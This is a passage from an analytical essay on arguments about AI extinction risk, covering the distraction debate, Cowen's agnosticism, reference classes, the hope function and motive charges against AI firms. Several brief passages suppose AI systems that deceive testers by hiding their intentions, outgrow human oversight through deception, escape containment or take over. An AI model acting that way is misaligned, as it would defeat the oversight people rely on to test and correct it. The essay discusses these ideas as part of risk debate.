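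The reconstruction also makes the critics' position harder to defend than it has to be. The second premise starts from all four effects together, but a critic could give up three and defend the fourth. Mitchell's version relies on none of them and assumes only that attention is limited. Swoboda and colleagues answer that attention to one risk can increase attention to others, but they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data may help reduce discrimination but do nothing to keep a very capable system under control. They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, which is weaker than saying it is false.

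Testing the claim requires specifying what extinction talk is supposed to reduce. It might reduce public concern about bias or job losses, news coverage of them, or the money and time that donors and legislators devote to them. Voters could remain as worried as ever about biased software while their parliament spent a year on a bill about superintelligence, so evidence about one of these effects does not settle whether the others occur.

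### Effects on public concern

The best evidence concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, in February 2024; 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom for the second, in May; and another 4,800 Americans for the third, in June.

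Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

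Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three measures in the third study. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risks, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the 69 hypotheses tested.

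| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
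| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing one, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Only one of the seven results for immediate harms was negative, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second study. Its corrected P value was 0.051, close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that the result should not be dismissed. Reading about human extinction may make harms such as discrimination seem smaller. However, there was no such fall in the larger third study, and in the second study the same headlines seemed, if anything, to make people think immediate harms were more likely.

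In every group of the third study, participants rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are more concerned about immediate risks. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the ratings show only that people think immediate risks are more likely, which is obviously true because some have already happened. The objection is fair, but he overstated the result when he called it "rather definitive" and wrote that existential headlines clearly increase concern about immediate risks. That increase was significant after correction only in the first study.

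The experiments questioned participants after a single brief exposure to five headlines, which is a much weaker influence than months of news. They cannot show what happens if extinction dominates the news for a year, or whether even the small effects they found last. The rating scales also let people give every risk a high score. A participant can rate both bias and extinction at 9 out of 10 but have time to write to a senator about only one of them. The researchers did ask some participants to rank risks and sign a petition, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Hoes qualifies the conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

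One critic, Arvind Narayanan, has withdrawn the argument. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) questioned the priority of extinction and argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. According to Mowshowitz's post, Narayanan responded to the experiments by admitting that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He noted that the experiments measured the opinions of individuals, not the influence of advocacy coalitions on policy. But he thought the fear had not come true in policy either, since the two coalitions had often benefited from each other despite their reluctance to work together.

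### Coverage, money and laws

Evidence on the press is thinner and mostly old. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for opinion pieces that mentioned AI. They found 318, but only 74 were actually about AI. Three readers split these up and coded each article for short-term risk, long-term risk or neither. Short-term risks received more emphasis from 2022 onwards, when warnings of extinction became prominent. The distraction argument predicts the opposite, although 74 articles from one country are a small sample and the researchers called their findings preliminary.

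In the count of news articles from six world regions, existential threats appeared in at most 9% of coverage. This is further evidence against the claim, since a topic with so small a share cannot have pushed out much else. But these figures come from before September 2026, when the resignation at Anthropic put extinction in headlines around the world, and coverage may have shifted since.

Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence on search interest and funding from a December 2023 analysis by an AI governance researcher whose own work is closer to the safety side. The researcher found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady after the spring of 2023, when extinction was in the news. The researcher also estimated how searches for existential risk affected other searches. When they rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), searches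 for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most other topics showed no clear effect. These estimates depend on the assumption that no hidden factor moved both kinds of search, which the researcher admitted was unlikely to be true.

Funding for work on present harms did not collapse either, at least at first. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023, a few months after the wave of extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. It also renewed its support for the research institute that Gebru founded. However, foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so figures from 2023 don't rule out a slower decline.

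Some legislators have repeated the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The Lords listed cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term risks, whereas Gebru and colleagues had asked regulators to look at exploitative labour. Because "present harms" covers such different things, money a government withholds from extinction research may not go to the harm a particular critic has in mind.

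The clearest case of displacement is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Of four roundtables about risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues defend this emphasis by comparing the event to climate summits, which discuss global warming and leave habitat loss to others. That may justify the choice, but the summit still had a limited number of places to allocate. The distraction argument is most convincing when a critic can name the limited resource, such as seats at a meeting, a regulator's staff or a line in a budget.

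### Rival interests or separate communities

Two fields of research lie behind the quarrel: AI safety, which concentrates on keeping capable systems under control, and AI ethics, which concentrates on fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for any of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, and 609 used both.

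Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Tracing links between co-authors for up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were random.

The division is real but less stark than it looks from the first number. About half of the 4,564 authors in the network mixed the two vocabularies in their work. People also tend to write papers with colleagues who study the same problem, so that number could be high even if the two fields were on excellent terms. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, which they take as a sign of fragility. But the share was still 52.9% when the labels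 were shuffled, so most of this dependence on a few people is not specific to safety and ethics.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the topics of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 papers on safety, up to July 2025. Kasirzadeh also has a post at Google DeepMind. Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they should, how to prevent malicious use, and how to teach systems human values, but their interests within these topics differ. On governance, for example, ethics researchers mostly want to establish who is liable for harm, while safety researchers want systems to be technically reliable.

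A language model also scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' concerns. It placed 95.4% of the papers in a category the researchers call disengagement. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Only 32 papers confronted the other side directly. Ethics papers did so more often (1.48%, against 0.34% of safety papers), for instance by arguing that talk of future threats obscures harm from present systems. Another 59 papers tried to build a joint approach. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers' ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and they revised some of their ratings after reading the model's reasons.

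The available evidence fits two separate communities better than two rival ones. Most researchers in each field ignore the other, both fields study some of the same problems, and ethics groups kept their funding and audience while extinction was in the news. If the fields were mainly rivals, their researchers would presumably attack each other's priorities more, and one field would lose money or public interest as the other gained. Open hostility appears mostly in interviews, statements and social media, which neither study of the literature covered.

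Rivalry may still matter in areas the studies did not cover. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out funding, lobbying and the sociology of the two communities, and say that these may be the main causes of confrontation. Reputation is also scarce, and a parliamentary committee that takes advice on extinction from one group will probably listen to that group on other AI questions. This gives opponents a reason to object even if no money is involved.

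Some people on the safety side make the reverse complaint, that talk of present harms distracts from extinction. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" had derailed efforts to prevent extinction. Mowshowitz claims that the ethics side's concerns have made the word "safety" so unpopular in the Trump administration that officials are slow to listen to warnings about extinction. He offers no data for this. His claim needs the same kind of proof as the one he rejects, such as an official decision or budget on extinction risk that would have been different if nobody had campaigned against bias.

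## Arguments from uncertainty, past predictions and the burden of proof

Nobody can safely build an AI system to find out whether it would destroy humanity, so both sides argue about what people should believe until better evidence arrives. They disagree partly about the burden of proof, which determines which side must produce evidence and which position stands if neither does. One person treats AI as an ordinary invention until somebody shows that it is different, while another treats a machine more capable than its makers as dangerous until somebody shows that it is safe. When evidence is scarce, these starting assumptions alone can determine what each person concludes.

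### Cowen's case for agnosticism

In March 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued for pressing ahead with AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. The Free Press reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). Cowen argues that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea of what would follow. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have it. He adds that people could not foresee the effects of fire or fossil fuels either. He concludes that nobody, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, can foresee the effects of AI.

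He therefore declines to argue with predictions of extinction on their own terms. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats extinction as a distant possibility, like every other specific future.

Cowen also explains why intelligent people talk themselves into expecting doom. He argues that destruction is easier to describe than how millions of people and institutions will adapt to a new technology. Someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will therefore find collapse easier and easier to imagine, and will mistake the growing detail for knowledge. Cowen calls this an "illusion of predictability".

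Cowen expects readers to object that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is impossible, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement to hold AI back. In his view, the remaining choice is whether people get something in return for the upheaval. He expects large benefits, including help with other existential risks, and wants the United States to go ahead with AI before China does. He also supports alignment work and has funded some of it.

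### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, so by his own estimate things would probably turn out well, but he objected to drawing that conclusion from uncertainty. He could not tell what the best version of Cowen's argument was, so he offered three readings and answered each.

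On the first reading, events that kill all of humanity are extremely rare, so expecting one requires strong evidence, which nobody has in such an uncertain situation. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and there would be no past cases to consult, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship was harmless.

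The second reading is that AI could lead to many outcomes, and extinction is only one of them. The aliens might also be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might have died long ago. Alexander points out that he could make the starship seem as safe as he liked by inventing more possibilities.

On the third reading, a claim without proof has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the early weeks of the coronavirus outbreak, when, as he recalls, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. They had found no evidence because nobody had yet studied the question.

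Cowen did not commit to the third reading, since he granted that extinction was possible. But Alexander fairly objects to the phrase "distant possibility", which could mean 1% or 33%. These probabilities would justify very different policies. A writer who uses the phrase can avoid the charge of dismissing the risk without defending a number.

The starship example shows that ignorance does not imply safety, but not that AI resembles a starship. Readers find the ship alarming because somebody with unknown purposes has already built it and can cross interstellar space. Those who think engineers will design AI step by step deny that people will ever be in that position with AI.

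### Why counting scenarios fails

A calculation shows what is wrong with the second reading. Suppose that someone who knows nothing about AI gives extinction and survival a probability of 1/2 each. The same person then divides survival into seven cases, such as AI curing most diseases, enriching a few firms or disappointing its investors. If these seven cases and extinction are all treated as equally likely, the chance of extinction falls to 1/8, although the person has learned nothing.

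A pessimist can use the same trick by counting survival as one outcome and splitting extinction into seven, such as death by engineered viruses or mass starvation. Treating all eight outcomes as equally likely raises the chance of extinction to 7/8. The faces of a die are equally likely because the die is symmetrical, but nothing makes imagined futures equally likely.

Cowen's claim that all specific scenarios are unlikely can be true of each scenario even if their combined probability is large. If a hundred different disasters each have a probability of 0.3%, and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 30%.

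Alexander's own rule for ignorance has the same defect. He says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But exactly one of these three statements must be true: AI will kill everyone, AI will take control without killing everyone, and AI will do neither. They therefore cannot each have a probability of 50%. The rule gives a definite answer only after someone has decided how to divide the possibilities.

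Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered Cowen's post line by line, tried to avoid the problem by arguing that the danger does not depend on any particular scenario. He shares Cowen's enthusiasm for nearly every earlier technology, but he worries about AI that is smarter and faster than people, is easy to copy, and pursues goals. He thinks such an AI would take control of the future by default, and that most goals it might have would leave no room for humans. In his view, humans will survive only if specific things go right.

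Mowshowitz adds that a vague forecast can be reliable. Someone who saw the first fires could not have predicted cities, but could have guessed that humans would use fire to dominate the Earth at the expense of other animals. He also says that if everyone must eventually board the plane, people should first work on making it safe.

One part of this reply has the same weakness as the argument it answers. Mowshowitz is right that most possible arrangements of matter would be worthless by human standards, but the future will not be a random choice among them. Companies train AI systems towards particular behaviour. The likelihood of disaster depends on how well that training works, and someone who thinks it works badly has to argue for that directly.

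### What can be said for Cowen

A better defence of Cowen starts from a distinction, which economists associate with Frank Knight, between situations where the odds are known, as in roulette, and those where nobody has a sound way to calculate them. In the second kind, a figure such as 33% expresses a feeling more than a measurement. Cowen can be read as saying that such figures should carry little weight in a decision, and that people should prefer actions that do well across many futures, such as becoming richer and more knowledgeable, and correct their course as evidence comes in. Some of this caution is justified historically, because large changes have depended on wars, politics and accidents that no chain of reasoning about a technology would include.

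Cowen moved closer to this position in a November 2023 column for Bloomberg, which Advisor Perspectives (2023) republished. He proposed asking what to do given that nobody will stop AI, instead of asking "What is your 'p' for doom?" His answer was to make AI better and safer.

But this kind of agnosticism also gives someone who puts the risk below 1% a reason to be less sure of safety, just as it gives Yudkowsky a reason to be less sure of disaster. Cowen does not apply it evenly. In his post, he predicts that the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad. In his column, he says that AI is more likely to lower total existential risk than to raise it, a few paragraphs before admitting that nobody has a scientific way to measure this. His answer about the plane also depends on a forecast that other countries would not agree to wait.

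Cowen accepts that AI may become powerful. According to the Cato Institute, he and hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology figures later signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. He disagrees with Alexander and Mowshowitz about what anyone can infer from that possibility.

### The demand for models and published research

In 2023 Cowen also began to ask those who warn about extinction for a mathematical model of the risk. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a post on LessWrong, quotes him on the podcast EconTalk. People who worry about climate change or COVID can point to models that others inspect and test against data. Cowen said that twenty years of serious discussion about AI and extinction had not produced "a single model".

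One commenter replied by imagining an observer ten million years ago who asks for a mathematical model of the threat that the descendants of apes posed to the descendants of ground sloths. There was no trend to extrapolate, because the two groups lived on different continents and a sloth could have crushed an ape. Anyone worried about the threat could only have told speculative stories about apes that invent weapons. The example shows that a real danger may have no model, but it doesn't help anyone tell real dangers from the many imaginary ones that also have no model.

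Another commenter suggested modelling one step of the argument, the claim that AI will improve itself faster and faster. In the video game Factorio, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until the ore runs out. A compiler, a program that translates and optimises code, can optimise itself but soon has little left to gain. A useful model would show which of these AI resembles. The commenter offered $300 for one and sensibly added that it would need more work if it implied that a self-improving AI should have destroyed the world in 1982.

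A third person had built a simple simulation in which AI systems at first became better aligned, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeded human oversight. Cowen, who received a copy, reportedly agreed that it was interesting but not evidence. He was right, since a model without data only shows what follows from its assumptions. But for the same reason, no model could have met his challenge by itself, and he was asking for data about systems that did not yet exist.

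Multiplying a series of probabilities does not solve this problem. *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), a blog post prompted by another of Cowen's requests for a model, takes up a proposal by the writer Rohit Krishnan to adapt the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several factors. Such a formula makes each assumption visible, but its result depends on how many steps the author divides the argument into. Six steps at 80% each give a 26% chance of disaster, and ten give 11%.

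Economists have since produced formal models of a related question. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who must choose between faster growth and a lower risk of extinction. In their best case, a well-aligned AI runs a fully automated economy that grows roughly as fast as computing power, historically 20–30% a year. In other cases, a misaligned AI takes over and humanity dies out, either at once or later. They find that even a low risk of extinction justifies heavy spending on safety, and that the planner may prefer not to develop such an AI if the risk cannot be eliminated. Critics can inspect this model, as Cowen wanted, but it takes the probability of extinction as an input, so they cannot use it to determine whether that probability is 1% or 50%.

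Cowen's column raised two further objections. The first was that worries about AI lacked the extensive peer-reviewed research that supports worries about the climate. The literature on AI risk has grown but remains small by comparison. The review by Bareis and colleagues covered 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk. A lack of research is a good reason to hold a belief tentatively, but it is weaker evidence that the belief is false, especially if few people have studied the question.

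The second objection was that financial markets showed no sign of doom. Cowen argued that someone who expected the world to end could profit before then by betting that share prices would fall and become unstable, and that almost none of the pessimists he asked had done so. The calm in the markets is some evidence that investors did not expect a disaster soon. But investors have no special knowledge of alignment, and the bet pays only if prices fall while there is still time to spend the money. A pessimist who expects AI to make companies extremely profitable before any disaster would expect to lose money by betting against them.

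### Which past cases to count

People who cannot calculate a probability directly often look for a reference class, a set of past cases to compare with the new one. Alexander shows how easily two people can choose different classes. One says that none of the roughly hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, so the rate is about 0%. The other says that a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out each time, so the rate is about 100%. Alexander offers the second argument only as a counterargument. People on LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

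Both counts are less reliable than they sound. A disaster can still happen after a hundred cases without one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary case with a disaster and one without, so the estimated probability of disaster in the next case, after s disasters in n cases, is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For inventions this gives 1/102, or about 1%, which would still be an alarming probability of human extinction. The record of inventions is also biased, because nobody would be alive to count an invention that had killed everyone.

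The list of species has worse problems. A population that gradually evolves into another has not been killed off by it, so some of the dozen cases may not be killings. No species on the list built its successor and chose how to train it. More intelligent species also do not always exterminate less intelligent ones, since chimpanzees have not wiped out mice.

One way to choose a reference class is to ask which features of past cases caused their outcomes and whether AI shares them. People have survived their inventions largely because the inventions did nothing without someone to use them, and because people could study accidents and try again. Inventions are the better comparison if AI remains a tool in this sense, but rival species become more relevant if AI systems pursue their own goals and resist correction. The dispute over reference classes therefore depends on the disagreement that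 Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews, over whether designers can anticipate and control what AI does.

It also helps to define the reference class before counting, and to check whether a slightly different definition changes the answer. Someone who is unsure which class is right can combine two. For species, with twelve extinctions in twelve cases, Laplace's rule gives 13/14, or about 93%. A person who gives inventions a 90% chance of being the right comparison, and species 10%, gets a total of about 10%, nearly all of it from the species comparison. This shows that a sceptic cannot reach a very low number just by preferring inventions, but must be almost certain that the species comparison is wrong. It doesn't show that the risk is 10%, because the weights are made up and the species count is weak.

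### False alarms

Critics also answer warnings by pointing out that earlier ones came to nothing. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander describes a version used against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety testing of very large models. The critics said that safety advocates had worried about models that took 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, then about models ten times larger, and then ten times larger again. Since the earlier models had turned out to be harmless, the critics concluded that the advocates were plainly too nervous.

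Alexander replies with a story about a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud. Then the patient takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that 100 mg might kill, not that it would. Alexander concludes that such a warning does not count as a failed prediction when nothing happens.

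This is nearly right, but a safe result is still evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies will build six more generations of models. There is a 40% chance that none is dangerous, and each generation has a 10% chance of being the one that causes a catastrophe. Imagine 100 possible worlds, 40 without a dangerous generation and 10 for each of the six. If three generations pass safely, 30 of the worlds are ruled out and 70 remain. Danger still lies ahead in 30 of the 70, so its probability has fallen from 60% to 43%. The fourth generation is the dangerous one in 10 of the 70, so its probability has risen from 10% to 14%.

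| Generations passed safely | Chance that danger still lies ahead | Chance that the next generation is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 43% | 14% |
| 4 | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |

The total danger falls while the danger of the next step rises. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied this pattern with a traveller who waits for a late bus. The traveller knows that 60% of routes are still running, and that a running bus is equally likely to come in any of the next six five-minute intervals. If L is the initial chance of the event, n the number of steps and i the number that have passed without it, then:

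total chance = L(n − i)/(n − iL)

chance at the next step = L/(n − iL)

Falk and colleagues also describe police searching a neighbourhood house by house for an escaped prisoner. Each empty house should make the police more doubtful that the prisoner is in the neighbourhood, but also more careful when they approach the next door.

In the AI example, critics who point to the false alarms are right that three safe generations should make people less worried overall, but it would be wrong to infer that the fourth needs less testing than the first. Alexander is right about the next step, but his examples make the total danger seem more certain than it is. He uses drugs, which are all toxic at some dose, and Fidel Castro, who had to die eventually. Both outcomes were certain from the start, so a safe record so far could not make them less likely. Alexander argues that AI must likewise become dangerous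 at some point, and it would be surprising if AI could never help a terrorist or hack an important system. But a system that can do those things does not necessarily cause extinction, so the 40% chance of no catastrophe should stay in the calculation.

The result also depends on when each side expected trouble. Suppose the total danger is still 60%, but it grows with capability, with chances of 0, 0, 5, 10, 20 and 25% for the six generations. After three safe generations, the total falls only from 60% to 58%. If the same chances come in the opposite order, it falls to 11%. A critic who appeals to past safety should therefore show that the theory under attack predicted danger early. A safe result is also weaker evidence if a dangerous model could pass unnoticed.

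### When failed predictions discredit a forecaster

Alexander accepts that some people deserve to lose credibility. His example is an invented character, Penny Panic, who says before every election that a Republican victory will end American democracy. Unlike the toxicity of a drug at rising doses, this danger does not have to grow each time until it happens. How much trust Penny should lose depends on how confident she was. If she gave a 90% chance of dictatorship each term, the probability of three terms without one was, by her estimate, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. After three such terms, a listener who had trusted her and a relaxed friend equally should almost ignore her. If she gave 2%, the probability of three quiet terms was 94%, and the listener has learned very little.

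Alexander applies the same arithmetic to the war in Ukraine, where some people feared that each new delivery of Western weapons might provoke Russia to use a nuclear weapon. He compares a theory that each delivery carries a 2% chance of a nuclear strike with a theory that it carries none. If the two theories start out equally likely, three deliveries without a strike lower the probability of the first only from 50% to 48.5%.

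A failed forecast can discredit its author if it was confident and specific and had a deadline. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. That did not happen, which was a good reason to distrust his later forecasts about population. It was a much weaker reason to distrust other people's warnings about other dangers, although sceptics sometimes cite Ehrlich against anyone who predicts a catastrophe. A critic of AI safety should therefore name the person who was wrong and quote the prediction. Alexander's account of the quarrel over SB 1047 does not identify anyone who said that a model of a given size would cause a disaster.

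Some forecasts about AI are specific enough to test. Growiec and Prettner list predicted dates for AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, ranging from 2027, in two well-known essays, to 2047, in the AI Impacts survey. If 2027 passes without such a system, the writers who chose that year should lose some credibility about timing, and the surer they were, the more they should lose. Their arguments about what such a system would do could still be correct.

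Sceptics also have a record of predictions. Alexander notes that people used to answer predictions of rapid progress by saying that nobody could know when advanced AI would arrive, and then carried on as if it were decades away. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admits failing to foresee generative AI. In 2014 Aaronson thought that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet ought to produce a much better one, but assumed that the experts had a good reason for not trying it. Many of Aaronson's colleagues later expressed confidence that language models would soon plateau for lack of new text. That has not happened, and by the standard that sceptics apply to alarmists, the failed prediction should count against the colleagues who were most confident.

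### Proof of safety and tiny probabilities

Those who warn about AI can also place the burden of proof where it suits them, most simply by demanding that companies prove a system safe before they build it. Governments require something similar of drug makers, which is generally seen as fair, but a drug maker can run a trial that satisfies the regulator. No accepted test could show that a superintelligence would be safe, so in that case the demand amounts to a ban. A ban may be justified, but its supporters then have to defend it as a ban and account for its drawbacks.

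A rule that counts only the dangers of acting will miss the harm done by not acting, which can be large. In a passage that Alexander discusses in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, Aaronson recalls the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They felt certain they were saving the world from meltdowns and radioactive waste, and they dismissed the industry's assurances as self-serving. Where utilities burned coal instead, they produced more air pollution and carbon dioxide.

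The usual reply is that a nuclear accident leaves survivors who can learn from it. Even a gambler with good odds should not stake everything on each bet, because a single loss would leave nothing to bet with. With a 90% chance of winning each bet, a gambler who stakes everything ten times in a row has only a 35% chance of still having any money. This is a strong argument for caution about AI if extinction is a realistic outcome, but that is disputed. There is also a practical reason to put some of the burden of proof on companies, since they have models and test results that outsiders lack.

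A second way is to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ people, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing that future equals an expected loss of ten million lives, which would outweigh most benefits of a new technology. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on LessWrong, objects that this reasoning can let a small chance of catastrophe override political liberty and technological progress. The post criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has argued that states may need far greater powers, including surveillance, to stop somebody from inventing a devastating technology.

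Cowen criticizes a looser form of the same argument in his column. He says that people who worry about AI ask for a probability of doom and, since zero is obviously the wrong answer, move directly from "not zero" to extreme caution. Cowen is right that this step is too quick, since the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes is not zero either. Multiplying the probability by the size of the loss only makes the step look rigorous, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, and the result differs a thousandfold between them. The same calculation also gives a reason to hurry if AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction from some other cause. Similarly, Growiec and Prettner found that in their model, the promise of enormous wealth can outweigh even the risk of extinction if there is no limit to how much extra wealth can improve people's lives.

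Many people who warn about AI risk do not need the argument from tiny probabilities. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of extinction. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, that is an expected loss of 400 million lives. A critic who rejects this figure has to argue that 5% is too high, and cannot simply object to reasoning from tiny probabilities.

### Forecasts that no event could refute

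A warning can also become impossible to disprove. Someone may take a model's misbehavior in a test as a sign of danger, and respond to good behavior by saying that a dangerous model would hide its intentions. Each remark is reasonable alone, because a capable system might deceive its testers. But under probability theory, the two results cannot both raise the estimated risk.

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%, expects a 20% chance that a certain test will reveal deception, and would raise the estimate to 50% if it did. The estimates after each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result, must average 30%, so the estimate must fall to 25% if the test finds nothing (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%). A person who refuses to lower the estimate after a good result should not have planned to raise it after a bad one. The fall may be small if the test is easy to fool.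 The same rule applies to sceptics, who cannot dismiss a failed test as a harmless quirk if they would have treated a clean one as reassuring.

People who warn about AI risk have already been wrong about some developments. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a post from within the AI safety community, says that early discussions spent much effort on whether a superhuman AI could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet. Its author knew of nobody who had raised the possibility that companies would gradually release useful AI tools and connect them to the internet for profit. This mistake does not refute the fear of losing control, since an AI that is already online does not need to escape. But people who held the same fear before and after the mistake should be able to say what development would have made them less afraid.

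## Arguments about the motives of those who warn and those who dismiss

When evidence cannot settle a forecast, people often ask what the forecaster stands to gain. In a motive argument, someone answers a claim by pointing to the interests or identity of the person who makes it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that talking about the risks "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". People who dismiss the risks face accusations too, mostly about their investments.

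### Charges against those who warn

Some critics think the warnings are advertising. As Alexander summarizes their reasoning, an AI smart enough to kill all humans must be smart enough to do a customer's office work. The blogger Rod Trent jokes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that Anthropic "does not need to invent a new marketing department" because it already has one, called existential risk. David Karpf, who studies political communication, takes a milder view in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). He thinks people in the laboratories believe their warnings and that hype is a by-product. If he is right, a company can profit from sincere warnings.

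Others accuse the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry or firm shapes rules for its own benefit. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson cites the airlines as a precedent. He writes that they took control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that regulated them, and that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline).

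David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, has made this charge repeatedly. In October 2025, after Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote an essay about his fears, Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", TechCrunch reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025). He repeated the charge in November 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators based inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next one. Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", saying it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and start-ups cannot, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

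People in more than one party share this suspicion. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies may want rules to "cement their market position and block new competitors". On the left, Noah called Trump a fool in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) for saying that AI needs no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

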